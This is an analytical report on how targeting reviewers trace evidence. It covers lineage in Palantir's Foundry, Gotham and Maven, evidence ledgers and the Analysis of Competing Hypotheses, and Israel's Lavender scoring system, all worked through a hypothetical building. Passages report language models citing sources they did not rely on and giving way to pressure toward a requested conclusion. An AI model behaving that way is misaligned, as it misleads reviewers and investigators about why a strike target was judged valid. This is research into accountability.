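The graph of Building 14 would look the same if the informant had invented the weapons. It also wouldn't show the clinic note, which was never connected to the nomination. Finding the note would require searching every system for records that mention the building or its coordinates. Removing the records already in the graph would leave a list of those that played no part in the nomination. The note would be on that list if the search had access to the right system and the analyst had identified the building in a way the search could match.

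Missing connections can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the partner agency never revealed its informant, its report would appear on the graph as a separate origin. A reviewer might then conclude that the two reports were independent, when the graph shows only that nobody recorded a connection. PROV helps somewhat by letting users record the provenance of the provenance itself, including who entered a set of links and when. W3C illustrates the need for this with decision makers who receive the same piece of knowledge from several sources. With this record, a reviewer could at least see that the partner agency had supplied the account of its own report's origin, and could ask whether anyone had checked it.

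### Too large to store, and too large to read

Tracing every value takes a lot of storage and time. Zhao and Krishnan (2024), in *Compression and In-Situ Query Processing for Fine-Grained Array Lineage*, point out that the lineage is often larger than the data. Adding two tables of a million cells each can generate tens of megabytes of links. In their 2025 tests, tracking made simple cell-by-cell operations up to 5 times slower and operations that combine many cells up to 44 times slower. The extra time was under 50 seconds for about 100 million cells, which would be acceptable for a planned target but might not be for a dynamic one.

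Much of this data is repetitive, so it compresses well. If each output cell depends on the input cell in the same position, one short rule can replace a million links. For regular operations like this, Zhao and Krishnan reduced the lineage to about 0.3% of its original size without losing information, and users could search it without decompressing it. The links between human reports follow no such pattern, but there are far fewer of them, so storage limits are unlikely to prevent a targeting system from recording that two reports share an informant.

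Compression does not help a reviewer, who would still face a graph with thousands of nodes. One remedy is to hide detail until somebody asks for it. PROV allows a single derivation to stand for a chain of activities, which a user can expand when necessary. Another is to list only the minimal sets of records that would each support the conclusion. The number of sufficient sets can grow exponentially with the size of a database, because adding any irrelevant record to a sufficient set produces another one. The list of minimal sets that Cheney and colleagues describe is much shorter, and it stays the same however a programmer words the query.

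What a summary hides matters a great deal. A summary that grouped Building 14's evidence by organisation would show two agencies but hide the informant they share. A summary based on minimal sets would fit on one line: "Image detection, plus either one informant or a record last checked nine years ago."

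## Opening the source reports behind an object on the screen

Drill-down means opening the original report or image behind a summary, score or map symbol. A reviewer who sees "four sources agree" next to Building 14 would need to drill down to discover that two of the four are the same person. How much the reviewer can trace depends on how the software stores information, and some of the best-known military platforms do not organise it by report.

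Those platforms come from Palantir, a US company that makes software for combining and analysing data. Foundry is its general-purpose platform, and it sells Gotham mainly to defence and intelligence agencies. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System also runs on Palantir's software. Palantir publishes manuals for Foundry and Gotham, but the Maven documentation that CSIS reviewed is unpublished. The manuals are good evidence that a feature exists, but not that any military command has switched it on.

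### From reports to objects

An object stands for one real thing or event, such as a building or a flight. In Foundry, builders make objects out of ordinary tables, using the equivalents that Palantir's *Core concepts* sets out:

| In a table | In Foundry | For Building 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Row | Object | The building |
| Column | Property | Function |
| Value in a field | Property value | "Weapons store" |
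| Join between tables | Link | From the building to the partner agency's report |

A reviewer opens an Object View, a page that gathers the object's main properties, its links and any related analyses. Before Maven, according to CSIS, analysts might consult several disconnected systems and even printouts from different terminals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, estimated that they spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Another official recalled people moving detections by hand among eight or nine systems. Any of those transfers could break the link to a source, so a single platform could in principle keep better lineage than the separate systems it replaced.

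The disadvantage is that an object presents somebody's claim as a fact about the building. The informant may have said, "I saw crates in the long building behind the market," but the property reads "Function: weapons store" and doesn't show who made the claim or how uncertain it is. The reviewer will see those details on the object only if its designer thought to add properties for them.

In Gotham, a target is a separate record that points to an object. It has an optional field named "detectionReasoning", according to Palantir's *Create Target*. Users attach intelligence to the target item by item. Palantir's *Create Target Intel Target* requires each item to have a name, a time and a domain, such as imagery or human intelligence, but makes "confidence" and "source" optional. The software would therefore accept the partner agency's report on Building 14 with no source, unless the command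 had stricter rules. Filling in the source field might not help much either, because it holds plain text, and two items could name different agencies without mentioning the informant they share.

### Behind the words "weapons store"

When the reviewer clicks on "Function: weapons store", the value may have come from a data source or from a person who typed it in. Foundry has two rules for cases where they disagree. Palantir's *How user edits are applied* explains that, by default, Foundry keeps the human edit even if the source's value for that property later changes. If an analyst typed "weapons store" last year and the facility database now lists a clinic, the screen will still show a weapons store.

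The other rule keeps the newer value, but it compares the time of the edit with a single timestamp for the whole source row. An analyst might correct the function to "clinic" in March. If somebody then fixed the building's coordinates in the facility database in April and the row's timestamp changed, the function would revert to the nine-year-old "weapons store". Each rule makes sense for some kinds of data, but a reviewer would have to know which one applied.

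The reviewer can next open the record behind the property, which may contain useful columns that the builder never turned into properties, such as the date of the last check. The record may also be one of several that somebody merged into the object. The index in Palantir's *Map basics* lists Gotham functions for merging objects, separating them and retrieving information about the merge. A reviewer who suspected that the informant meant a different long building would want to use all three.

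A property can hold a reference to a media file, such as the original document or image, which users can preview. Palantir's *Using media in the Ontology* also describes extracting text from documents and transcribing audio. Because a property cannot hold a list of these references, an object with ten photographs needs another way to reference them, and the picture on its page might not be the one the classifier examined.

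A reviewer should see the full list of labels available to the classifier as well as the one it assigned, because even the right picture would not show the alternatives. If Building 14's classifier had no label for a clinic, it could not have identified one. In an early case that the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson recounts in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Microsoft found finer categories too difficult and reduced its labels to "people" and "vehicles", though the algorithms later improved.

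The reviewer can open the processing history by choosing "Explore data lineage" from a menu in the Object View, as Palantir's *The Ontology in Data Lineage* explains. Selecting a dataset on the graph then shows the code that produced it and its update history, which Palantir's *Exploring passenger data* demonstrates with airline records. But Palantir's *Graph elements reference* lists only data sources, datasets, object types, and products such as reports as nodes, not individual objects. Building 14 would therefore have the same graph as every other building of its type, and the informant would not appear on it as a shared source.

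Palantir's *Foundry Technical Overview* (2021) promises "full lineage" from data to decision. This vendor's claim may fairly describe how tables feed one another, but the documented graph does not provide the history of an individual target nomination.

The last layer is the history of user edits. Foundry can keep one, but Palantir's *Enable user edit history* explains that tracking starts only when someone turns it on. The history also leaves out changes that arrive through a data pipeline, even if they alter what the reviewer sees. Palantir's *Edit History* calls this history an "immutable audit trail" because end users cannot modify or delete it. However, someone who can change the settings can switch tracking off, which permanently deletes the history for every object of that type.

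If a command set up approval as an "action", a separate feature called the action log would record who approved a nomination and when. According to Palantir's *Action log*, the log can also store properties that the action did not change, so a command could save the age of the facility record alongside each approval. That would come close to the fixed copy an investigator needs. But the log covers only successful actions taken after someone has enabled it, and it cannot copy properties from a field that refers to several objects at once. Building 14's four items would therefore need separate fields or some other workaround.

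Palantir does not guarantee that the server will load the version of an object shown on the user's form. If a new detection arrived just before the reviewer pressed "approve", the log might record a version that the reviewer never saw.

Some information can appear without any clicks. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a brochure for the company's targeting application, describes warnings about ageing intelligence, a list of changes to each target, and links to no-strike lists. These would be useful on Building 14's first screen if they work as advertised. But a no-strike check would find the clinic only if somebody had already put it on the list, and an age warning based on the latest detection would not flag the old facility record.

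### What is public about Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to military work, including reviewing drone video that it had too few analysts to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main industry partner. Maven Smart System is one of the project's products. Manson described its screen to Democracy Now! as "Google Earth for war", a map of white dots with details such as location and whether something is friendly or hostile.

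Palantir makes the map interface, while Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others make the computer-vision models that feed it, according to Manson. CSIS explains that the models find possible targets in drone or satellite video and that a yellow box then appears around them on the user's screen. A user who opens the box may reach the video, but a different organisation may hold the model's training data and test results.

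Estimates of Maven's size vary. Industry sources told CSIS that US Central Command's count of 179 data sources has grown significantly since 2024. CSIS estimated that Maven had roughly 80,000 users in 2026 by taking a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and applying Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months. Manson spoke of more than 25,000 accounts at the end of March 2026, which is probably the safer figure because it is not an extrapolation. She also told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that every US combatant command uses the system.

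In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven Smart System would become a program of record, which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's budget. Manson reported that the change was due by the end of September. NATO has its own version. Rozouvan (2025) reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that allies agreed to buy it without a competition, in a procurement that took only six months, and expected to have it in use in May 2025.

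Users can confirm or correct the models' labels in the interface, and analysts remain responsible for doing so. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up targeting without reducing rigour, but gives no error rates to support this. Confirming a label also verifies only what the label describes. An analyst might correctly confirm that a picture shows stacked crates without knowing that they hold medical supplies. If the screen listed the detection and the analyst's confirmation separately, a reviewer could easily count one image as two pieces of evidence.

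There may also be fewer people to notice such mistakes. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, where the earlier cell had more than 2,000. Rozouvan (2026, *Special Report*) understood from conversations with Palantir representatives that a person can approve a target and the software can automate the connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet, which has little room for a lineage graph.

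The Pentagon has not published what a Maven nomination contains or which fields are compulsory. Public sources also do not show whether every map symbol leads to an original report, whether the system detects when two reports come from the same informant, or whether it saves what a reviewer had on screen. A record of the screen would matter to an inquiry such as the Pentagon's into whether Maven played a role in the Minab strike.

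### Links that will not open

A reviewer who finds the link to a source report may still lack permission to open it. Foundry's strongest access controls are markings, labels that restrict data to people with the matching permission. Anything derived from marked data inherits the marking unless someone deliberately removes it, so if the informant's report is marked, a table built from it will be too. Palantir's *Classification-based Access Controls* describes the same principle for government secrecy levels, with derived data at least as restricted as the most restricted data behind it.

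There are good reasons for this, since a leaked report could get an informant killed. But the reviewer can end up in several quite different positions:

- **A locked item.** The reviewer can see that a dataset exists, along with its name and description, but cannot open it.
- **A blank.** The reviewer can see the object but lacks permission for one property, so the software shows an empty value, as Palantir's *Object and property security policies* explains.
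- **Nothing at all.** The reviewer lacks permission for the whole object or file, which therefore does not appear.

The locked item is the least harmful because the reviewer knows what to ask for. A blank could mean that nobody recorded the information. Palantir's *Property security markings* describes a small grey label that Foundry can display to show which markings guard a property. This label would help the reviewer tell a restricted value from a missing one.

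The third case is the most dangerous for Building 14. Palantir's *Markings* recommends markings where an organisation must hide that a file exists, and hidden files do not appear in search results. If the clinic note carried such a marking, a careful reviewer could search for every record that mentions the building, find nothing about a clinic, and approve the strike with more confidence than before the search.

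Access can also change during a review. A new marking immediately applies to everything derived from the data, and Palantir warns that this can lock out other users by accident. A link that worked for the analyst who drafted the nomination might fail an hour later for the reviewer.

Authorised staff can remove a marking in Foundry when they transform the data. They could therefore release a code for the informant, such as "source 4471", and keep the reports restricted.

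By contrast, rules that hide particular rows or properties filter what a person can read, but don't carry over to text derived from that data. Palantir's *Access control propagation* gives the example of a language model that retrieves protected data into its working text. The model can then return a summary that has no connection to the original rule. An analyst with broad access could therefore generate a summary and pass it to a reviewer who can read it but can't open any of its sources.

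### Summaries with citations

Palantir connects language models to its platforms through a layer it calls AIP. The unpublished documentation that CSIS reviewed lists several Maven tools, including Maven Threads, which works with documents users upload, and Maven Agent Studio, which provides assistants with access to an organisation's information. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. A reviewer could not open that many detections to check a paragraph the model wrote from them.

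Citations address this by linking each sentence to a document, but they add a step that can fail in two ways. The cited document may not support the sentence, which is a failure of citation support. Or it may support the sentence but have played no part in producing it, which is a failure of citation faithfulness. Here the model writes what it would have written anyway, then attaches a document that fits.

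Researchers have measured both problems outside the military. Wu, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, tested seven language models on 800 medical questions. The cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Wallat, Heuss, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model had not relied on the document it cited.

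These figures don't measure Maven's error rate. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, and a tool that works from a fixed folder of reports has fewer ways to go wrong than one that searches the web. Still, the studies show that a working link is weak evidence for the sentence it follows. The faithfulness result matters more to an investigator than to a reviewer. A reviewer can use the informant's report if it mentions weapons, whether or not the model used it. But the citation could mislead an investigator who wants to know why the summary called the building a weapons store.

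Building 14 also shows how a summary can mislead even when every citation is accurate. Suppose the model writes, "Two human intelligence reports place weapons in the building", and cites both. Both links open, and each report does place weapons there, but the reader will assume that there are two witnesses, even if both reports rely on the same one. The sentence "there are no indications of civilian use" is harder to check, because no single document can support it. The citation would have to lead to a list of the systems that were searched and those that the searcher couldn't access.

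Investigators may not be able to rerun the model that wrote a nomination's summary. Maven's language tools have used Anthropic's Claude, but in 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation that requires vendors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. Anthropic has challenged the decision in court. Whatever the court decides, the copy of a nomination saved at approval should include its summary.

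Software could avoid some of the risk by counting independent sources from recorded links between reports and informants, then inserting the number into the summary. If those links were missing, it could insert "independence unknown", a warning that a language model asked for a fluent paragraph might well leave out.

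## Evidence ledgers and the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

A reviewer can't judge how strongly independent sources support a nomination just by counting them, even if the count is correct. An evidence ledger therefore gives each item a weight. Probability theory has an exact rule for setting and combining weights, but the rule requires numbers that targeting staff seldom have. Intelligence agencies more often teach the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which an analyst marks each item as consistent or inconsistent with several possible explanations.

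### Adding up the evidence

The exact rule starts with the prior odds, which describe how likely the conclusion was before anyone looked at the evidence. If one building in ten of this kind is a weapons store, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Each item then has a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of getting that item if the building is a weapons store, divided by the probability of getting it if the building is something else. Multiplying everything together gives the posterior odds:

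posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of item 1 × ratio of item 2 × …

A ratio above 1 supports the conclusion, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 makes no difference. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so an analyst can write the ledger as a column of weights and add them up. The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, called the logarithm of the ratio the weight of evidence. The weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio.

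With invented numbers, the ledger for Building 14 might look like this:

| Entry | Odds or ratio | Weight in decibans |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 9 | −9.5 |
| Classifier's detection | 6 | +7.8 |
| Human source's report | 4 | +6.0 |
| Partner agency's report | 4 | +6.0 |
| Facility record, nine years old | 3 | +4.8 |
| Clinic note | 1/20 | −13.0 |

The clinic note nearly cancels the detection and the informant's report combined. The total depends on whether the note is in the ledger and on how many times the informant appears:

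| What the ledger contains | Posterior odds | Probability of a weapons store |
|---|---|---|
| All four original items, treated as independent | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| The same items, with the informant counted once | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| The informant counted once, plus the clinic note | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |
| The informant counted twice, plus the clinic note | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |

When the probability drops from 97% to 89%, the chance of being wrong more than triples, from about 3% to 11%. Double counting matters more once the note is in the ledger, because it makes the building still look more likely than not to be a weapons store. Staff who found the note but missed the shared informant could reach the wrong conclusion even though they had all the evidence.

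Multiplying the ratios works only if the items are independent once we know what the building is. Otherwise, the ratio for each new item has to take the earlier items into account. Once the informant had told the story, the partner agency would probably have passed it on whether or not it was true, so its report should get a ratio close to 1, or somewhat higher if the agency had checked the story first. There may also be less obvious links. If the informant was only repeating what the building was known for years ago, the informant's account and the facility record have partly the same basis, and even 8 to 1 is too high.

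### Where the numbers would come from

The classifier's ratio is the easiest to measure. If it flags 60% of real weapons stores and 10% of other buildings, the ratio is 6. Testers would need buildings similar to Building 14 with verified contents, which may be hard to arrange in enemy territory. The ratio describes the classifier as a whole and doesn't identify which parts of the image produced the score.

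Staff would need to know how often the informant reports weapons where there are some and how often where there are none. A source grade such as "usually reliable" gives neither figure. An informant who claimed that every building held weapons would be right about every real weapons store, but the claim would be worthless because it would be equally likely whether or not weapons were there (a likelihood ratio of 1). Past reports are useful only if someone checked them, and an army probably learns more about the buildings it captures or attacks than about those it leaves alone.

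The ratio for the facility record depends on how often buildings change use within nine years. A command could estimate this by rechecking a sample of old records, which seems feasible if staff can find the time.

The prior odds may be the most contentious entry. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, note that an analyst can base them on a known frequency, on subjective knowledge, or on an even chance. With the informant counted once and no clinic note, the choice matters a great deal:

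| Starting assumption | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 building in 100 is a weapons store | 42% |
| 1 building in 10 | 89% |
| An even chance | 99% |

Software that started every nomination at "50–50", which sounds neutral, would make thin evidence look overwhelming.

A ledger should therefore show whether each number came from a test, a person's estimate or a default setting. Reviewers can still learn from rough numbers by changing them and seeing how the result changes. For example, setting the detection's ratio to 1, as though the classifier had never run, would cut the probability from 89% to 57%. That drop is a reason to check the image first, as in the lineage example, even if the ratio isn't exactly 6.

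### Heuer's eight steps

Richards Heuer developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) for intelligence analysts working on particularly difficult problems. His chapter on the method appears in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book based on articles written between 1978 and 1986. He argues there that analysts tend to pick the answer they suspect is right and then check whether the evidence supports it. They often find plenty of support but fail to notice that much of it would fit other answers equally well.

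His procedure has eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who have different perspectives.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis, including assumptions and the absence of things you would expect to see.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant.
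4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and delete items that do not help to distinguish between them. Save the deleted items in a separate list.
5. Work down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Ask what would happen to the conclusion if a few critical items were wrong, misleading or open to another interpretation.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, including those you rejected.
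8. Identify future observations that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

The third and fourth steps depend on what Heuer calls diagnosticity, or how well an item of evidence separates one hypothesis from another. He gives the example of a high temperature, which is a sign that a patient is ill but is little help to a doctor in working out which illness it is.

A small matrix for Building 14, with the clinic note included, could look like this:

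| Evidence | Weapons store | Clinic | Disused building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's detection | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Informant's account, received by two routes | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Facility record, nine years old | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Note that the building is now a clinic | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| **Items against** | **1** | **1** | **3** |

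The detection is consistent with a clinic because the classifier could have mistaken crates of medical supplies for ammunition. The old record fits all three hypotheses, since a former weapons store could still be in use, could have become a clinic or could be empty. Under the fourth step, the analyst would move the record to the separate list. The two serious hypotheses are then tied, and the matrix shows that the analyst should check the informant and the clinic note.

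Without the note, no evidence would count against the weapons store hypothesis. The method might still help, because in the second step the analyst asks what they should expect to find if each hypothesis were true. For a clinic, this might include patients arriving, ambulances, or an entry in a list of health facilities.

Heuer also distinguishes an unproven hypothesis, which has no evidence for it, from a disproved one, which has evidence against it. Analysts should keep an unproven hypothesis until they can disprove it. Before writing "there is no evidence that the building is a clinic", an analyst should ask whether such evidence would have reached the files they searched. Heuer gives the example of India's nuclear tests in 1998. US intelligence had reported no indication that India would test in the near term, and he argues that the method would have made analysts consider the possibility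 that India was hiding its preparations. His argument has the benefit of hindsight, but whether evidence is being hidden is a good question for a reviewer to ask.

This requires someone to list "clinic", or at least "civilian use", as a hypothesis. Heuer accepts that people are rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities, so he recommends using a group. If the only hypotheses were a weapons store, a barracks and a vehicle depot, the analyst could complete every step without considering a clinic.

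### What counting the marks leaves out

The marks in the matrix are a rough version of likelihood ratios. Heuer allows analysts to replace them with the probability of seeing each item of evidence if the hypothesis is true. Dividing one such probability by another in the same row gives the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses. The two methods differ mostly in how analysts fill in and total the cells.

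*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a version of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses that scores how consistent each item of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst adds up only the negative scores. In the paper's example, one hypothesis scores +2 on four items and −2 on the fifth, and another scores 0, 0, +1, 0 and −1. The second ranks as more likely because its negative scores total −1 rather than −2, even though it has almost no support.

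They suggest that this rule may come from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. A single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but claims in intelligence work usually concern a particular case, and one piece of evidence rarely settles them. The clinic note, for instance, could be mistaken or describe the building next door.

The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses also has no step for prior odds. Suppose an analyst adds a fourth hypothesis for Building 14, that it is a clinic with weapons hidden in it. The detection, the informant's account, the old record and the clinic note are all consistent with this hypothesis. It therefore ranks first because no evidence counts against it, however rare such buildings are. In a ledger, a rare kind of building would start with long odds against it, and evidence that merely fits would not be enough to overcome them.

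The result also depends on how analysts use the scale. If the clinic note scores −2 against a weapons store and the informant's account scores −1 against a clinic, the clinic leads by a point. If another analyst scores the note at −1, the two hypotheses tie. Listing the partner agency's report on its own row adds another point against the clinic, so the hypotheses tie if the note scores −2, and the weapons store leads if it scores −1. Mandel and colleagues give a similar example in which three analysts agree about the evidence but rank two hypotheses in three different ways, because each has a different threshold for a −2.

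Attacking a clinic is worse than leaving a weapons store alone, so a commander has reason to require a higher probability before approving a strike. That doesn't justify counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. Ignoring supporting evidence makes the analysis less accurate, and it isn't reliably cautious because it also discards any evidence that the site is a clinic.

### Tests with analysts

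After the 2004 US intelligence reforms made structured techniques compulsory, ACH became one of the best known. A US government handbook calls it highly effective for large amounts of data but, as Mandel and colleagues point out, cites no evidence. The experiments so far give little support for this claim.

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment with 24 employees of a research and development corporation, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) published the same experiment in a journal. The participants assessed three explanations for an explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa* in 1989: a crewman had rammed the powder bags too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. They read 60 items of evidence in four rounds. The early rounds favoured the first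 and third explanations, and the later rounds contained more evidence against them. Twelve participants learned ACH and filled in a matrix as they read. The other 12 read the evidence without a matrix and filled one in at the end.

Cheikes and colleagues tested for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants seldom mistook evidence against their preferred explanation for evidence in its favour, but they gave more weight to evidence that supported it. Among people with no experience of intelligence analysis, ACH greatly reduced this effect. The correlation between how much they believed an explanation and how strongly they rated the next evidence for it was 0.19 with the method and 0.77 without. Among experienced analysts, the method made no significant difference. Each group had only five to seven people, so the size of the benefit is very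 uncertain. The study also could not test whether ACH led people to the truth, because nobody has conclusively established the cause of the explosion.

A later experiment tested 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Mandel and colleagues and Dhami and colleagues each published part of the results. Because both papers draw on the same experiment, counting them as independent confirmation would repeat the mistake in Building 14's summary.

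The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 characteristics (such as speaking a particular language) were in each tribe, and which of these characteristics the man had. This was enough to calculate the answer with the multiplication rule, assuming the characteristics were independent. The most likely tribe was the second largest, with a probability of 46%, ahead of the largest at 31%. Half the analysts had just completed ACH training and were told to use it, while the others could work as they liked.

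| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in each probability | 26 percentage points | 21 percentage points |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

The differences in the first three rows could be due to chance, and they offer no sign that ACH made analysts more accurate. The last difference is statistically significant and fits the complaint that the method doesn't account for prior odds. Both groups did badly, given that random guesses would have had an average error of 33 points.

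ACH did make analysts much better at recognising which characteristics were informative. The correlation between their ratings and the true values was 0.68, compared with 0.17 for analysts who did not use it. However, those who rated the characteristics well were no more accurate in their final judgments. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working through the evidence row by row helps analysts judge each item, but the crude scoring then makes poor use of what they have learned. Better ratings could still help a reviewer who has ten minutes and needs to know which item to open first.

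ACH's supporters could object that the task was artificial, because real evidence doesn't come with exact percentages. The researchers reply that if the method doesn't help with a neat problem, there is little reason to expect it to help with a messy one. That is a fair reply about scoring, but it is less convincing for the first two steps, because the analysts received all four hypotheses and all the evidence at the start. The experiment therefore could not show whether ACH leads people to think of a clinic as a possibility or to search another system for a note, which is where Building 14's analysts would most need help.

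A separate British experiment used a scenario adapted from the pre-war intelligence on Iraq's weapons to test the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to the UK's intelligence community. ACH had no statistically significant effect on how many participants showed confirmation bias or were unduly influenced by the order in which they received the evidence. The sample was small, giving the experiment only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so a modest benefit remains possible.

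Simple arithmetic improved the 50 analysts' estimates more than their training did. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each person's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across the group. The average error fell by 61%, from 23 points to 9, and most of the benefit of averaging came with three people. Averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount, so much of the gain came from smoothing out noise. But only the real analysts' averages also ranked the tribes more accurately. A command could ask three analysts to weigh a nomination separately, although all three would overstate the case if none of them knew about the shared informant.

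### The matrix as a record

Supporters of ACH also argue that the completed matrix is useful to reviewers even if filling it in doesn't improve the analyst's judgment. Heuer describes the matrix as an audit trail that shows what evidence the analyst used and how they interpreted it. People who disagree with the conclusion can find the cell they would have filled in differently.

Dhami and colleagues checked whether the same 50 analysts' conclusions matched their written work. For 16 of the 25 trained analysts, the conclusion matched the matrix that was supposed to explain it. For the other nine, a reviewer who relied on the matrix would have been misled about how the analyst reached the answer. Among the untrained analysts, all 16 whose work allowed the comparison reached conclusions that matched their notes.

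The scores in the cells were also unreliable. Only one of the 25 trained analysts applied the scoring scale consistently to every item, so a −1 in one row could mean the same as a −2 in another. Only five relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as they had been trained to. Most added up both consistent and inconsistent evidence, which is arguably more sensible, but a reader who assumed they had followed their training would misunderstand the totals. Many of these matrices were therefore readable but not faithful, in the sense used for nomination records.

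Heuer writes that the matrix should not dictate the conclusion, and that an analyst who disagrees with it has left something out and should go back and add it. If so, the nine mismatches show that analysts skipped that step, and better training or software prompts could fix some of them. But Dhami and colleagues also cite earlier research in which army intelligence officers resisted using the method even after training and repeated instructions, so a record that busy people must go back and correct will often stay uncorrected.

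A matrix is still useful when it contradicts its author's conclusion. A reviewer can count the marks, see that they favour a clinic, and ask why the analyst concluded that the site was a weapons store. This check takes a minute and might stop a bad strike. The same contradiction could go unnoticed in a smoothly written paragraph. The row and column headings also show which explanations and evidence the analyst considered, so a reviewer who saw no column for civilian use would know to ask why it was missing.

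Small changes to the method may improve the record. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of 20 students in which a tool prompted users for the premises behind each conclusion and for critical questions about them. Students who used the tool stated more of their assumptions than those who used ordinary ACH, and their reasoning was easier to repeat. It's unclear whether the prompts also made them more accurate. For Building 14, one critical question might be "Do any of these rows come from the same person?"

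An investigator would need the separate list as well as the finished matrix, because the fourth step removes items that the analyst considers useless, such as the nine-year-old record. Without the list, the investigator could not learn that anyone had looked at that record. Each cell would also need an author and a time. Otherwise, an analyst could reach a conclusion first and fill in a matching matrix afterwards, and nobody could tell that matrix apart from one that had guided the decision.

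The experiments with the *Iowa* and the four tribes tested the people who filled in the matrices. No participant had to review someone else's matrix, with or without a missing row, so none of this shows how well a matrix works for the person who receives it.

### Matrices filled in by language models

The obvious way to save time is to have a language model fill in the cells, and *GroundWork* (2026) describes a system that does this. The analyst writes two competing judgments, and the software finds relevant evidence in a collection of documents. It labels each piece of evidence with its stance towards each judgment and displays the results as a matrix, with one row per piece. In a test scenario about dependence on China for processed minerals and magnets, reading the matrix alongside the sources led to one main question, which was whether the United States or its allies could expand their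 own processing and magnet manufacturing fast enough.

This division of labour is sensible because a person chooses the hypotheses and can check the cells against the documents. But the evaluation used worked scenarios and expert feedback, which can show that people like a tool but not how often it marks a cell wrongly. For Building 14, the software could still miss the clinic note and give the informant two rows.

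Language models might be more useful at the start of an analysis, when people tend to overlook possibilities. *Before the Action* (2026) benchmarks how well models discover hypotheses and includes ACH among a wide range of analytic techniques. If a model suggested "clinic", "school" and "empty" for every building, it would take the analyst a few seconds each time to consider them, and even a poor suggestion would do little harm if a person then considered it.

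Relying on a model for the marks themselves is riskier. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading language models and found that those most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed by pressure towards a particular conclusion. This matters for targeting because the request itself may favour one conclusion. An analyst who asks a model to "assess the evidence that Building 14 is a weapons store" has already singled out one hypothesis, and a model chosen for its high test scores might be especially likely to support it.

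A command could check for this by having the model fill in the same matrix several times, changing the order of the hypotheses and wording the request both for and against the nomination. The reviewer would then see which cells changed. If the model rated the detection "inconsistent" with a clinic in one run and "consistent" in the next, the reviewer would have a good reason to open the image. A stable answer could still be wrong if every run relied on the same incomplete file.

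## Dividing a model's score among its inputs

People choose the weights in a ledger and the marks in a matrix, so a reviewer can ask them why. A machine-learning model gets its weights from training examples, and often nobody can explain those weights by looking at them. Israel's Lavender is the best-known reported case of software that scored people as possible targets. *‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, reports that the software gave people in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. The article also describes a book about such systems by the then commander of Israel's intelligence unit 8200. His examples of features that could raise a person's rating include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Fortune (2024) lists social media connections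 among the inputs.

Abraham's sources told him that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was male. +972 reported that the army did not require officers to check why Lavender had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. Fortune could not verify these accounts.

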